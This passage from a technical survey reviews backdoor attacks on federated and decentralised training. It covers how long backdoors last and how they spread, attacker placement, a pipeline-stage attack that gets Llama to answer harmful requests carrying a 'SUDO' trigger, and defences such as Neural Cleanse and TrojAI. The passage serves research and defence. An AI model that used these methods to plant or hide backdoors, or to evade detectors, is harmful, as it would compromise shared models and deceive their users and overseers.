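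After the attacker's round, honest clients continue to train the shared model, and their updates can overwrite the backdoor. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, measure durability by a backdoor's lifespan. If $\theta_t$ is the shared model $t$ rounds after the attacker leaves, the lifespan is

$$l=\max\{t:\text{ASR}(\theta_t)>\kappa\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a threshold that they set at 50%.

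How long a backdoor lasts depends partly on when the attacker plants it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the first rounds disappeared quickly, because the model was still learning common patterns and the combined honest updates were large. Those planted after about 1,000 rounds, as the model was converging, tended to last a long time. Federated models often continue to train while people use them, so an attacker may have many opportunities to plant a backdoor late in training.

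How long a backdoor lasts also depends on its trigger. A backdoor for cars in front of a striped wall worked better than one for green cars, perhaps because green cars more closely resemble images that honest clients hold. In the text task, common trigger sentences and rare target words made the model forget the backdoor faster. One of these weaker backdoors still worked for more than 20 rounds after a single attack.

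The decline is not always steady. On CIFAR-10, the ASR dropped shortly after the attack and then rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that the attacker trains in small steps and finds a backdoored model very close to the current shared one. Honest clients' larger steps at first move the shared model away from it, but later training tends to bring the model back to a region where the backdoor works. Testing the shared model during the drop could therefore wrongly suggest that the backdoor had gone.

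### Smaller and more durable attacks

Later attackers have tried to make their updates harder to notice, their backdoors longer lasting, or both. One way is to use inputs that honest clients rarely have. Zhang and colleagues take two such backdoors from *Attack of the Tails*. In one, the attacker wants the model to label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and in the other, to label handwritten sevens from a Swedish collection as ones. Few honest clients train on similar inputs, so few of their updates correct the wrong label.

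A rare trigger can also reduce the size of the update, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The sentence "pasta from Astoria is delicious" required an update of size 53.3. Replacing "is" in the trigger with the rarer "tastes" halved this to 26.7, while replacing the target output "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5. The easiest backdoor to plant therefore joins an unusual trigger to a common target output, but ordinary users will seldom enter such a trigger.

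*Neurotoxin* keeps the trigger but puts the backdoor in weights that honest clients barely change. In a typical round, most of the honest clients' combined change falls on a small share of the weights. If honest clients pushed one weight back by 0.2 per round and another by only 0.001, they would undo a malicious change of 0.5 in three rounds for the first weight and 500 rounds for the second.

The attacker cannot know in advance which weights honest clients will change, but can see how the shared model changed in the previous round. Let $S$ be the set of weights that changed most in that round, and $g$ the gradient on the poisoned data. The attacker trains with

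$$\tilde g_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } i\in S,\\ g_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

which leaves the busiest weights alone. If $S$ is too large, the remaining weights cannot easily learn the backdoor and its lifespan falls again.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten text and image tasks. One malicious client took part in each attacking round, and malicious updates made up about 0.2% to 1% of the total in the main tests. The server clipped updates throughout. The table gives lifespans for next-word prediction on Reddit posts. The baseline is the same attack without the restriction on weights.

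| Test | Baseline lifespan (rounds) | *Neurotoxin* lifespan (rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 32 | 122 |
| 100 clients per round instead of 10 | 56 | 154 |

On most tasks, *Neurotoxin* made backdoors last two to five times as long. The gain was largest for the one-word trigger. The word was common, so honest clients often updated the weights that the baseline attack relied on. The advantage shrank when the server added noise to the updates, because noise affects every weight, including those that honest clients don't update. The noise reduced the lifespan from 70 rounds to 41 with *Neurotoxin* and from 17 to 13 without it.

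A later test did not reproduce the benefit. Lian and colleagues adapted *Neurotoxin* to a single attacker with image patches and compared it with the same attacker using ordinary training. In all six combinations of dataset and model, the average ASR was lower with *Neurotoxin*, by 0.1 to 9.4 percentage points at the end of the attack and by 0.1 to 4.8 points after 100 further rounds. They warn that their version may be weaker than the tuned original. The lifespans in the table also come from text rather than images, so the two results do not directly conflict, but the benefit may depend heavily on the task and on tuning.

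An attacker can also optimise the trigger itself. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) observe in *A3FL* that earlier attackers either fixed the trigger in advance or fitted it to their own data and model, without considering how the shared model would change. The resulting backdoors had a low ASR when the attacker could contribute little, and they faded quickly once the attacker stopped. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes the *A3FL* attacker as adapting the trigger adversarially so that it still works as the shared model changes.

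Lian and colleagues group two other single-client attacks, IBA and Chameleon, with *Neurotoxin* as attempts to keep a backdoor working after the attacker leaves. IBA's name refers to "irreversible" backdoors. Chameleon uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent some examples as similar and others as different.

Triggers can also look natural. In SABLE, the attack that *Beyond Corner Patches* proposes, an image-editing model adds sunglasses to photographs of faces or a small blue cap-shaped symbol above a stop sign. Malicious clients then train on an objective with four parts:

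- correct labels on clean images
- the target output on triggered images
- different internal representations for the clean and triggered versions of the same image
- weights close to those of the current shared model

The attack also restricts changes to important weights, as in *Neurotoxin*. It achieved a high attack success rate (ASR) and kept accuracy on clean inputs close to that of honest training, whether the server used plain averaging or one of several aggregation rules designed to resist malicious updates.

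SABLE assumes a much stronger attacker than *Neurotoxin* does, one controlling perhaps 10% to 20% of all clients. The baseline attack it was compared with also lacked the additional parts of SABLE's training objective, so the baseline's weaker results may reflect that difference more than any advantage of natural triggers over patches.

### Splitting the trigger among colluding clients

Colluding clients can split a malicious update among themselves. In the one-parameter example, five clients could each send a change of 1.0 instead of one client sending 5.0, and the average would still be 1.5. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack, the malicious clients split their updates this way whenever the server chose several of them in the same round.

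The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2020, divides the trigger among several malicious clients. For example, if the full trigger is four short bars near the corner of an image, each of four clients adds one bar to its training images and gives them the target label. When the model is in use, the attacker shows it all four bars together. Xie and colleagues reported that this attack was more effective, longer lasting and harder to detect than one in which a single client used the full trigger. Many later attacks build on DBA, and it has become a standard test for defences.

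Lian and colleagues argue that the comparison behind these claims changed both the trigger and the number of attackers. DBA split the trigger among four attackers instead of using one attacker with the full trigger, so the server received more poisoned updates. They reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with a full trigger used by the same attackers. An earlier benchmark, BackFed, used equal shares of attackers and found the split trigger weaker, but it did not match the amount of trigger in each training image.

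To separate the two effects, they did 875 training runs in paired comparisons. Runs in a pair used the same clients, data and sequence of chosen participants. In the main setting, 100 clients held non-IID data, and the server chose ten of them at random in each round. The attack lasted 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds with only honest clients. The malicious clients did not scale their updates. The table gives the average ASR of the full trigger on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common image network.

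| Malicious clients | What each one trains on | ASR when the attack ends | ASR 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Full trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| Four | Full trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Four | One piece | 86.4% | 43.6% |
| Four | Two pieces, with overlaps between clients | 88.4% | 56.6% |

Going from one attacker to four raised the ASR by about 36 points at both times. Splitting the trigger among the same four attackers made almost no difference at first but left the ASR 9.6 points lower after 100 honest rounds. Making the pieces overlap recovered this loss, even though each training image carried only half of the full trigger.

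Adding attackers raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every repetition of all 30 comparisons, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 points. The largest gains came from tests with 14 attackers; the largest gain with four attackers was 64.6 points. In comparisons that allowed equal tuning of training for both versions of the attack, splitting changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

On two small networks, splitting the trigger initially seemed to weaken the attack by more than 50 points, because the experimenters had chosen the amount of local training to suit the full trigger. When the malicious clients trained for longer, the split trigger did slightly better than the full one on average.

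Lian and colleagues also recreated one of DBA's test settings, in which the attackers send scaled updates one after another. After 100 honest rounds, four attackers with one piece of the trigger each kept an ASR 8.5 points higher than a single attacker who sent one malicious update, which is broadly consistent with the original claim. But four attackers who each used the full trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that single attacker, and a single attacker who sent four malicious updates came within 6.1 points of the four with the full trigger. Most of DBA's advantage in this setting therefore came from the number of malicious updates.

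### Where the pieces are and what the model learns

Splitting the trigger can help when the pieces are far apart. In DBA's usual layout, the pieces are bars only a few pixels apart. Lian and colleagues moved the bars farther apart and measured the difference between the split and full triggers after 100 honest rounds, using the same four attackers each time.

| Dataset and network | Pieces close together | Pieces in the four corners |
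|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −9.6 points | +16.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −16.5 points | +10.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale, ResNet-18 | −7.0 points | +18.5 points |
| German road signs, ResNet-18 | −1.3 points | +2.6 points |

On the colour images with ResNet-18, moving the pieces to the corners barely changed the ASR of the full trigger but raised that of the split trigger by 28.5 points. The cause is unclear because the corner layout changes both the distance between the pieces and their position in the image. The benefit was also absent on two small networks, where the corner split initially did about 63 points worse than the full trigger. The experimenters did not repeat that test with longer local training.

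The experiments suggest that the model learns several triggers that each work partly by themselves, rather than the one combined trigger that DBA's design implies. For every model, Lian and colleagues measured the ASR of all 15 combinations of the four pieces. The best single piece had a median of 86% of the full trigger's ASR in models from split attacks, compared with 19% in models from attacks with the full trigger. Of 60 models from split attacks, 19 gave the target output at least 80% of the time in response to one piece alone, and none needed all four.

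A defence that blocks only the full pattern might therefore leave a usable backdoor. Lian and colleagues examined 15 published papers that used DBA to test attacks or defences, and none had checked the individual pieces. On CIFAR-10, splitting the trigger did not make malicious updates more likely to be accepted by three server rules for rejecting or down-weighting suspicious updates.

These experiments tested only image patches split into four pieces, with at most 14 malicious clients, so the findings may not hold for text, semantic triggers or triggers that the attacker optimises during training. The server used plain averaging except in the tests of server defences. Each comparison had only five repetitions, and even if a change had no effect, all five would point in the same direction with probability $2\times(1/2)^5$, or about 6%. After seeing the main results, the experimenters added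 365 of the 875 runs, including those on corner layouts and DBA's own setting, and they describe these added runs as exploratory.

### Repairing the shared model

Lian and colleagues then tried three ways to remove the backdoors from the finished CIFAR-10 models, using only 100 clean images. One was fine-tuning on those images. Another, fine-pruning, first removes neurons that respond little to clean images and then fine-tunes the model. Neither had much effect. With ResNet-18 and the pieces close together, for instance, fine-pruning lowered the split attack's ASR only from 86.4% to 85.9%.

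The third method, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the target output. It then adds this pattern to clean images and trains the model to label them correctly. This reduced the ASR of the full trigger to between 12% and 58%, depending on the attack, the layout and the network, and lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. It also weakened the individual pieces, and no piece still worked in a model where the full trigger had stopped working.

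The repair was least effective against split triggers in the corners. It reduced their attack success rate from 92.7% to 58.4%, compared with a drop from 85.7% to 35.4% for the full trigger in the same layout. The gap between the two grew from 7 to 23 points, and the split trigger did better in all five repetitions. Lian and colleagues do not yet know why it resists this repair. They tested only one configuration of each method, so a server with more clean images or different settings might remove more of the backdoor.

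## How a backdoor travels between nodes without a server

In decentralised learning, an attacker sends a malicious update only to its neighbours. They average the update into their own models and send the result to their own neighbours, which spreads the backdoor beyond the nodes the attacker can reach directly. A backdoor that enters the shared model in federated learning instead reaches every client the server chooses in the next round.

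### Spread by repeated averaging

We can show the process with one number per node, which is 0 for a model with no trace of the backdoor and 1 for the attacker's model. Every node has three neighbours and averages its number with theirs, giving each of the four a weight of 1/4. At the start, the attacker's number is 1 and all the others are 0.

After one round, each of the attacker's neighbours holds

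$$\frac{0+1+0+0}{4}=\frac14.$$

A node two steps from the attacker still holds 0, because its neighbours all held 0 when they sent their models. One round later, it receives 1/4 from the neighbour it shares with the attacker, and its number becomes $\frac14\times\frac14=\frac1{16}$. A node three steps away reaches 1/64 in the round after that. If two equally short routes lead from the attacker to a node, their contributions add up. After $t$ rounds, node $k$'s starting value contributes to node $i$'s value with weight $(W^t)_{ik}$, where $W$ is the averaging matrix used earlier.

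What happens in later rounds depends on whether the attacker also averages. The smallest network in which every node has three neighbours has four nodes, all linked to each other. If the attacker averages like everyone else, all four nodes hold 1/4 after the first round and stay there. If the attacker ignores incoming models and sends 1 in every round, the number $x$ of each honest node changes to

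$$x'=\frac{1+3x}{4},$$

which gives 0.25, 0.44, 0.58 and so on towards 1. The attacker's number never changes, so the averaging settles only when the honest numbers equal it.

Honest training pulls in the other direction. Suppose that it lowers each honest node's number by a fifth before the node sends its model. Then

$$x'=\frac{1+3\times 0.8x}{4}=0.25+0.6x,$$

and the honest nodes settle at 0.625. They never get rid of the backdoor while the attacker keeps sending it, but they don't absorb all of it either. The number describes a model's weights, and the ASR need not rise in proportion to it.

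### How far one attacker gets

Biswas and colleagues measured how a backdoor spreads when nodes have no defence. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on 16 nodes with non-IID data and three neighbours per node. One node attacked and ignored every model it received. The average attack success rate across the honest nodes passed 50% within 80 rounds and eventually exceeded 60%. The attacker's direct neighbours picked up the backdoor first, and their rate ended above 80%.

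Blocking some of the malicious updates helped less than one might expect. The average attack success rate still reached 55% when the honest nodes rejected half of them, and 34% when they rejected three quarters. Similarly, if the honest nodes in the four-node example block the attacker every second round, their number varies between 0.38 and 0.48, compared with 0.625 without blocking.

The backdoor also outlasted the attack. In another run, the attacker stopped after 100 rounds and waited 80 rounds before resuming. The average ASR fell by only 30 percentage points during the pause and rose again quickly afterward. At the rate assumed in the example, 80 rounds without an attack would have removed almost all of the backdoor, so actual training by honest nodes removes this kind of backdoor much more slowly.

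The results varied by dataset when two of the 16 nodes were attackers. The last column of the table shows the results for an idealised defence that is given the attackers' identities and rejects all their updates.

| Dataset | ASR, no defence | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, attackers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, moderately unequal data | 72.4% | 43.2% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10, very unequal data | 78.0% | 35.3% | 48.4% |
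| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 99.8% | 69.4% | 73.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes of photographs) | 46.9% | 28.3% | 48.2% |

Clean accuracy fell by 4 to 20 points, so these attacks did not meet the first condition for a backdoor very well. Biswas and colleagues attribute the loss to the attackers' refusal to average, which made their models drift away from everyone else's. However, an honest node would have no unattacked model to compare against to measure the loss.

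Language models showed no such loss. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) studied 16 nodes that fine-tuned a chat model together. Each node kept the original model frozen and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights. The nodes exchanged and averaged these adapters, about 80 megabytes each, instead of whole models. One attacker trained its adapter to make the model refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic", and ignored the adapters it received.

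In the runs with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the ASR of the worst-affected honest node reached 78% by the last of 24 rounds. Without an attacker, the refusal rate was 5%. Across two models and two datasets, the attacker's neighbours had an average ASR of 48% to 63%. Each average comes from three repetitions, which varied widely, with a standard deviation of up to 28.5 points. Loss on ordinary data was within about 0.01 of its value in runs where an ideal defence blocked the attacker.

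For about the first twelve rounds, the worst-affected node's refusal rate stayed close to that of a network with no attacker, then climbed steeply. Averaging alone would not cause this delay, since in the example a neighbour's number changes most in the first round. The delay probably comes from how a model's behaviour responds to a gradual change in its weights, or from the time the attacker's backdoor takes to form. An honest node that tested its own model in round ten, even with the right trigger, would have found almost no sign of the backdoor.

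Once the honest nodes have absorbed part of the backdoor, they pass it on to their own neighbours. Biswas and colleagues therefore argue that a defence in adapter training has to work at the attacker's direct neighbours, before they start relaying the backdoor.

### Where the attackers are

When all nodes have direct links to each other, it makes no difference which of them the attacker controls. The same is true when there is a server, because it puts every client one step from every other. In a sparser network, the position of the attacker's nodes does make a difference.

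Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *DBA-DFL*, tracked a malicious signal from node to node. One attacker trained its CIFAR-10 classifier to label a picture of a shark as a ship, although the dataset has no shark class. The researchers recorded how strongly the other nodes' models gave the same answer over the course of training. The further a node was from the attacker, the more its record differed from the attacker's. They attribute this to honest training along the way, which cancels part of the malicious change.

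The same study tested the distributed backdoor attack, which splits its trigger into pieces, in networks without a server. The ASR dropped significantly when the attackers were unevenly spread over the network, because some nodes were then far from any attacker. With 10 attackers among 40 clients, the split trigger also had a lower ASR than the undivided one. Liu and colleagues obtained a higher ASR than either by estimating the distances between attackers, grouping those close together, and giving each group a complete set of pieces. A split trigger in a decentralised network therefore seems to need all its pieces in each part of the graph.

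Attackers in that study could not choose their positions. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, considered attackers who can. As Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, summarise that work, it ranked nodes by measures such as these:

- degree, the number of neighbours a node has
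- PageRank, which gives more credit for links to nodes that are themselves well linked
- the clustering coefficient, the extent to which a node's neighbours are also neighbours of each other

The choice of compromised nodes substantially changed how well the backdoor worked.

Such measures score each node separately, so they can select two attackers that mostly reach the same victims. Gabrielli and Tolomei instead score a whole set of attackers $B$ by the total weight that flows from it to the honest nodes $H$ over $T$ rounds:

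$$\Phi_T=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\sum_{k\in B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(W^t)_{ik}.$$

In the four-node network with one attacker, every entry of $W^t$ is 1/4, so the score is $T/4$ whichever node is malicious. In a sparse network, an attacker's contribution to a distant honest node is zero until enough rounds have passed for its influence to arrive. The formula assumes each attacker adds a new push every round, and it leaves out the effect of honest training.

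They tested the score on networks of 50 nodes, 5 of them malicious, that trained for 30 rounds to classify handwritten digits. The attackers put a white square on 20% of their training images. Nodes averaged roughly four to five neighbours in every network, so differences in density cannot easily explain the results. The table gives the average ASR of the honest nodes.

| Network | Random nodes | Nodes with most neighbours | Nodes chosen by the score |
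|---|---|---|---|
| Tight groups joined in a ring | 38.6% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Tight groups with more links between them | 41.4% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| A few highly connected hubs | 19.7% | 49.6% | 59.5% |
| Loose communities with uneven members | 27.2% | 56.0% | 64.7% |
| Dense core, sparse periphery | 17.0% | 50.4% | 60.6% |
| Links only between nearby nodes | 32.3% | 29.3% | 48.9% |

In the network with a dense core, moving the same five attackers raised the ASR from 17.0% to 60.6%. In the two networks of tight groups, where most nodes have similar positions, moving the attackers made little difference. Placing them at the nodes with the most neighbours worked well in networks with hubs, but no better than random placement where links depended on location. Each figure is an average of five runs and some are quite uncertain, but the gap in the dense-core network is much larger than the uncertainty.

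The placement of attackers can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated a published test of BALANCE, a rule by which each node accepts only models close to its own. The test had 20 nodes, 4 of them malicious. With the attackers in their original positions, the average ASR was 39.2% on a random graph and 16.0% on a ring. With the attackers in the positions the score selected, it was 99.8% and 82.4%.

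These higher figures describe a worst case, in which the communication graph stays fixed during training and the attacker knows all of it and can compromise any node. An attacker who can only break into poorly protected machines may get results closer to those for random nodes.

### When the network dilutes the attack

In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025) report evidence that joint training can protect nodes against a backdoor. They simulated 100 moving vehicles, 94 of which had data. Each vehicle learned to recognise messages from a denial-of-service attack, which floods the network with traffic. The trigger was a particular position in the message, and the target output was "benign".

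When a vehicle learned alone, poisoning a small part of its data was enough to implant the backdoor. The attack success rate was 1.5% with no poison, 88.8% with 8% of the training examples poisoned, and 93.9% with 10%. When the vehicles exchanged and averaged models, poisoning ten of them raised the average success rate to just above 20%. It took 70 poisoned vehicles to reach 90%, even though the attacker altered 10% to 20% of the data on each.

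This result differs from the finding that one attacker among 16 nodes can bring the average above 60%, because the attacker in the vehicle study changes only the training data. A poisoned vehicle still runs the normal software, so it averages in its neighbours' models and loses part of the backdoor in every round. The attackers in the two 16-node studies controlled their own averaging and left out their neighbours' models.

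The four-node example shows how much this matters. Suppose that the malicious node now averages honestly, but its poisoned data move its number a fifth of the way towards 1 in each round. Honest training still lowers the other three numbers by a fifth. After averaging, all four nodes hold the same number $v$, which settles where

$$v=\frac{(0.2+0.8v)+3\times 0.8v}{4},$$

so $v=0.25$. The attacker who refused to average reached 0.625 against the same honest training.

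In a fully connected network of this kind, the number settles at the share of nodes with poisoned data, which would be 11% for ten of the 94 vehicles and 74% for 70 of them. The measured ASRs of about 20% and 90% follow the same pattern, although the vehicles were not all linked and an ASR is different from the number in the example.

The comparison between one vehicle and the network is also limited because the vehicle that learned alone was the one with the highest accuracy, so it may not be typical. The network figures are averages over all nodes, including the poisoned ones, so they are weak evidence of how far the backdoor spread to vehicles with clean data. With 70 poisoned vehicles, most of the average comes from vehicles that trained on the trigger themselves.

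Attackers who only poison data can do better by choosing their positions in the network. In Gabrielli and Tolomei's digit experiments, the attackers also trained in the ordinary way and averaged in honest models. They made up 10% of the nodes, about the same share as the ten vehicles, but reached an average ASR of 44% to 65% with well-chosen positions. Demir and colleagues conclude that distributed learning gives substantial resilience against an attacker with a limited budget. Their evidence supports this for an attacker who can alter data on a few vehicles, but it doesn't cover one who has taken over the vehicles' software.

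### Training in a pipeline

In all these networks, each node has a complete model or a complete adapter. Nodes can also divide one large model between them. In pipeline parallelism, each node holds a stage, which is a group of consecutive layers. With four stages, the model is

$$f=S_3\circ S_2\circ S_1\circ S_0.$$

A prompt enters $S_0$, which passes its results, called activations, to $S_1$, and so on until $S_3$ produces the output. During training, correction signals travel through the stages in reverse order.

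An early attack on this arrangement aimed only to ruin the model. In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), a malicious stage reversed the sign of the activations it sent or replaced its output with random noise. *SENTINEL* (2026) notes that nodes in current systems exchange activations and correction signals without verifying them, so corrupted values directly affect the other nodes.

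In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first backdoor attack on a pipeline. They divided Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small open chat model, into four stages of four layers and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled only the second stage and never saw the prompts or the model's answers. The backdoor was meant to make the model answer harmful requests that ended with the word "SUDO".

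Before the joint training, the attacker took a private copy of the public base model and trained its second stage to produce the backdoor, keeping the other three stages frozen. During the joint training, the attacker added the difference between the trained stage and the original to its own stage, a little at a time.

A separate safety classifier labeled the answers as safe or unsafe. With the trigger present, the final model gave unsafe answers to 94% of the harmful requests. The baseline model, trained without the attack, gave unsafe answers to about 20%, because fine-tuning on the finance data had weakened its safety training. Without the trigger, the backdoored model behaved much like the baseline and had almost the same loss on the finance task.

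Ersoy and colleagues then gave the finished model further safety training, and the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. When the attacker instead added the whole change at the start, the validation loss jumped visibly and the later safety training removed the backdoor.

In a pipeline where each stage exists on only one node, no honest copies of that stage dilute a malicious change, as they can in a network of complete models. Every prompt also passes through the altered layers, so the backdoor does not weaken with distance from the attacker. Some systems run several copies of each stage, and *SENTINEL* considers a design in which those copies share their weights. An attacker who controls one copy might then face dilution again, but Ersoy and colleagues did not test this.

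Ersoy and colleagues' results come from one small model, one fine-tuning dataset and one choice of stage. The attacker must know the base model and which layers it will receive. They consider it almost unavoidable that an attacker in decentralised training will know the base model, because participants need access to the weights. An attacker that doesn't know which layers it will receive could prepare a change for every possible stage in advance.

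*Backdoor in the Middle*, a post about this work from the company Gensyn, uses the attack to warn against assuming that an intermediate node is harmless. Two of the work's authors are based at Gensyn. No participant has access to the whole model during training. A node with four of the sixteen layers cannot turn a prompt into an answer by itself, so it cannot measure clean accuracy or test a suspected trigger without the other nodes' cooperation.

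## What one node can detect, and what distribution hides from it

A node that holds a complete model can test it for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. It can search for a pattern that behaves like a trigger, check individual inputs as they arrive, or compare the model's weights with those of models known to be clean or backdoored.

Most of these tests were designed for a buyer who receives one finished model from an untrusted supplier. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the largest trial of these tests in its TrojAI programme, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. A node in a distributed network has a harder task than the buyer because it must judge many unfinished models with less information about each.

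### Reconstructing a trigger

A backdoor is a shortcut to the target output. A clean road-sign classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign only if a large part of the image changes, while a backdoored one needs only a sticker. Neural Cleanse, the 2019 repair method mentioned earlier, looks for such shortcuts. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every image, then checks whether one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest.

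With $n$ clean images $x_i$, a mask $m$ and a pattern $\tau$, the search for label $t$ solves

$$\min_{m,\tau}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot\tau),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is small when the patched images receive the label $t$. The second adds up the values in the mask to measure how much of the image the patch covers, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for size. The defender uses gradients, as in training, but adjusts the patch and keeps the model's weights fixed.

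The search gives one patch size $s_t$ per label. Let $\tilde s$ be the median size. The defender then computes an anomaly index,

$$a_t=\frac{|s_t-\tilde s|}{1.4826\times\text{median}_u\,|s_u-\tilde s|},$$

and flags any label whose patch is smaller than the median and whose index exceeds 2. The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve.

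Suppose a classifier with ten labels gives patch sizes of 12, 70, 74, 78, 80, 82, 85, 88, 90 and 95 pixels. The median is 81 and the median distance from it is 7, so the denominator is about 10.4. The label with the 12-pixel patch has an index of 69/10.4, or 6.6. No other label exceeds 1.4, so the defender suspects a backdoor that targets the label with the 12-pixel patch.

The method assumes a small trigger that looks the same on every input. A faint blend doesn't fit this assumption because it covers the whole image, and neither does a warp, which isn't a patch. Reese and colleagues add that trigger reconstruction can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same label. Later methods relax some of these assumptions. UNICORN, for example, also searches over transformations of the input to look for triggers that are not patches.

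Searching for a backdoor can also take too long. If the backdoor affects only one class of input, such as stop signs, the defender has to search every pair of source and target labels, which means 90 searches for ten labels and 39,800 for 200. In one TrojAI round on models that locate objects in photographs, existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours per model, while the rules allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts reduced this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising searches early.

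Clean models can have shortcuts too. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, so a patch of grass works much like a trigger. The Purdue team's Ex-Ray method tries to filter out such cases. It finds the neurons that separate the source class from the target class on clean images, and compares them with the neurons that the reconstructed trigger affects. If the two sets mostly overlap, the pattern is probably an ordinary feature of the target class. This filter raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

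Researchers at Indiana University, another TrojAI team, showed that attackers can modify a backdoor to escape searches that rely on gradients, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that a model is clean.

### Checking inputs while the model is in use

STRIP, also from 2019, tests an input instead of a model. The defender blends the suspicious image with many clean ones and checks the model's prediction for each blend. Without a trigger, a blend of a cat and a truck should produce an uncertain prediction that changes with the clean image used. A strong trigger still produces the target output in almost every blend.

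If $p_{j,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for the $j$-th of $N$ blends, the score is the average entropy,

$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_c p_{j,c}\log_2 p_{j,c}.$$

Low entropy is suspicious. If a model with ten classes gives the target class 99% probability in every blend and divides the rest equally among the other nine, $H$ is about 0.11 bits. If it spreads its prediction evenly over four classes in every blend, $H$ is 2 bits. The defender measures $H$ for known clean inputs and sets the threshold so that only a small share of them, perhaps 1%, fall below it.

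STRIP needs the model's probabilities, clean images and a trigger that is the same for every input, according to *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). The paper's own test, TeCo, needs only the predicted label. It applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, to the image at five levels of severity and records the level at which each kind changes the label, or 6 if the label never changes.

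Clean images tend to fail at similar levels whatever the kind of damage, while triggered images resist some kinds and fail quickly under others. With four kinds of damage, a clean image might score 3, 3, 4 and 3, and a triggered one 1, 6, 6 and 2. The standard deviations are 0.4 and 2.3, and TeCo treats a high value as suspicious. In tests with seven attacks, Liu and colleagues report that TeCo separated clean from triggered images about 10% better than earlier methods that required more information.

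STRIP and TeCo can detect a backdoor only when someone uses it. During joint training, the honest nodes may never encounter a triggered input, so the tests would have nothing to flag.

### Classifying models by their weights

A defender can also look for signs of a backdoor in the weights without running the model. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, treat each weight as a coordinate and ask whether a flat boundary can separate clean models from backdoored ones. Let $T_i$ be the list of all weights in model $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the model is backdoored and 0 if it is clean. Their classifier estimates the probability of a backdoor as

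$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v\cdot T_i+b)}}$$

and chooses $v$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

A model may have a hundred million weights, but the defender has only a few hundred models to learn from. Huster and colleagues therefore keep the 25 blocks of weights that best distinguish clean models from backdoored ones, and then the 1,000 most informative weights within those blocks. If all the models started from the same public model, the researchers first subtract its weights, which leaves only the changes from later training.

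Simpler measurements do not work as well. On one set of image classifiers, the average size of the weights identified backdoored models no better than guessing, although a backdoored model might be expected to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that used the size of the weights in each block separately was right 64% of the time.

Models trained from different random starting weights are also a problem, because the same neuron can end up in a different position in each model. Sorting the weights within each block removes this difference. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 on road-sign classifiers. AUC measures how well a detector separates the two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For models with the same starting weights, sorting usually made the results slightly worse because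 it discarded useful information about position.

This approach depends on having many labelled examples. Huster and colleagues focused on TrojAI rounds with at least 40 training models for each architecture. A method from the University of California San Diego can work with just the model under test. It adds up the final-layer weights for each label and checks whether one total is unusually large. A backdoor has to move inputs from every other class to its target label, so that label's total tends to be higher. However, the normal difference between totals varies by architecture, so a reference set helps in choosing the threshold.

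A weight test estimates the probability that a model has a backdoor but doesn't reconstruct the trigger. It is fast because the defender doesn't have to search for a trigger, but it leaves other nodes little to verify. If they were given a reconstructed trigger, they could test it on their own copies of the model.

### The TrojAI rounds

The TrojAI rounds ran from 2020 to 2024. Test teams led by NIST trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks that included image classification, question answering, malware detection and simple games. The models ranged in size from a few layers to 9 billion weights.

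In most rounds, NIST divided the models into a public training set, a hidden test set and a second hidden set to check for overfitting. Research teams submitted software, which NIST ran on its own machines without internet access or human help. In later rounds, NIST released fewer training models, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored, to encourage methods that work with little data.

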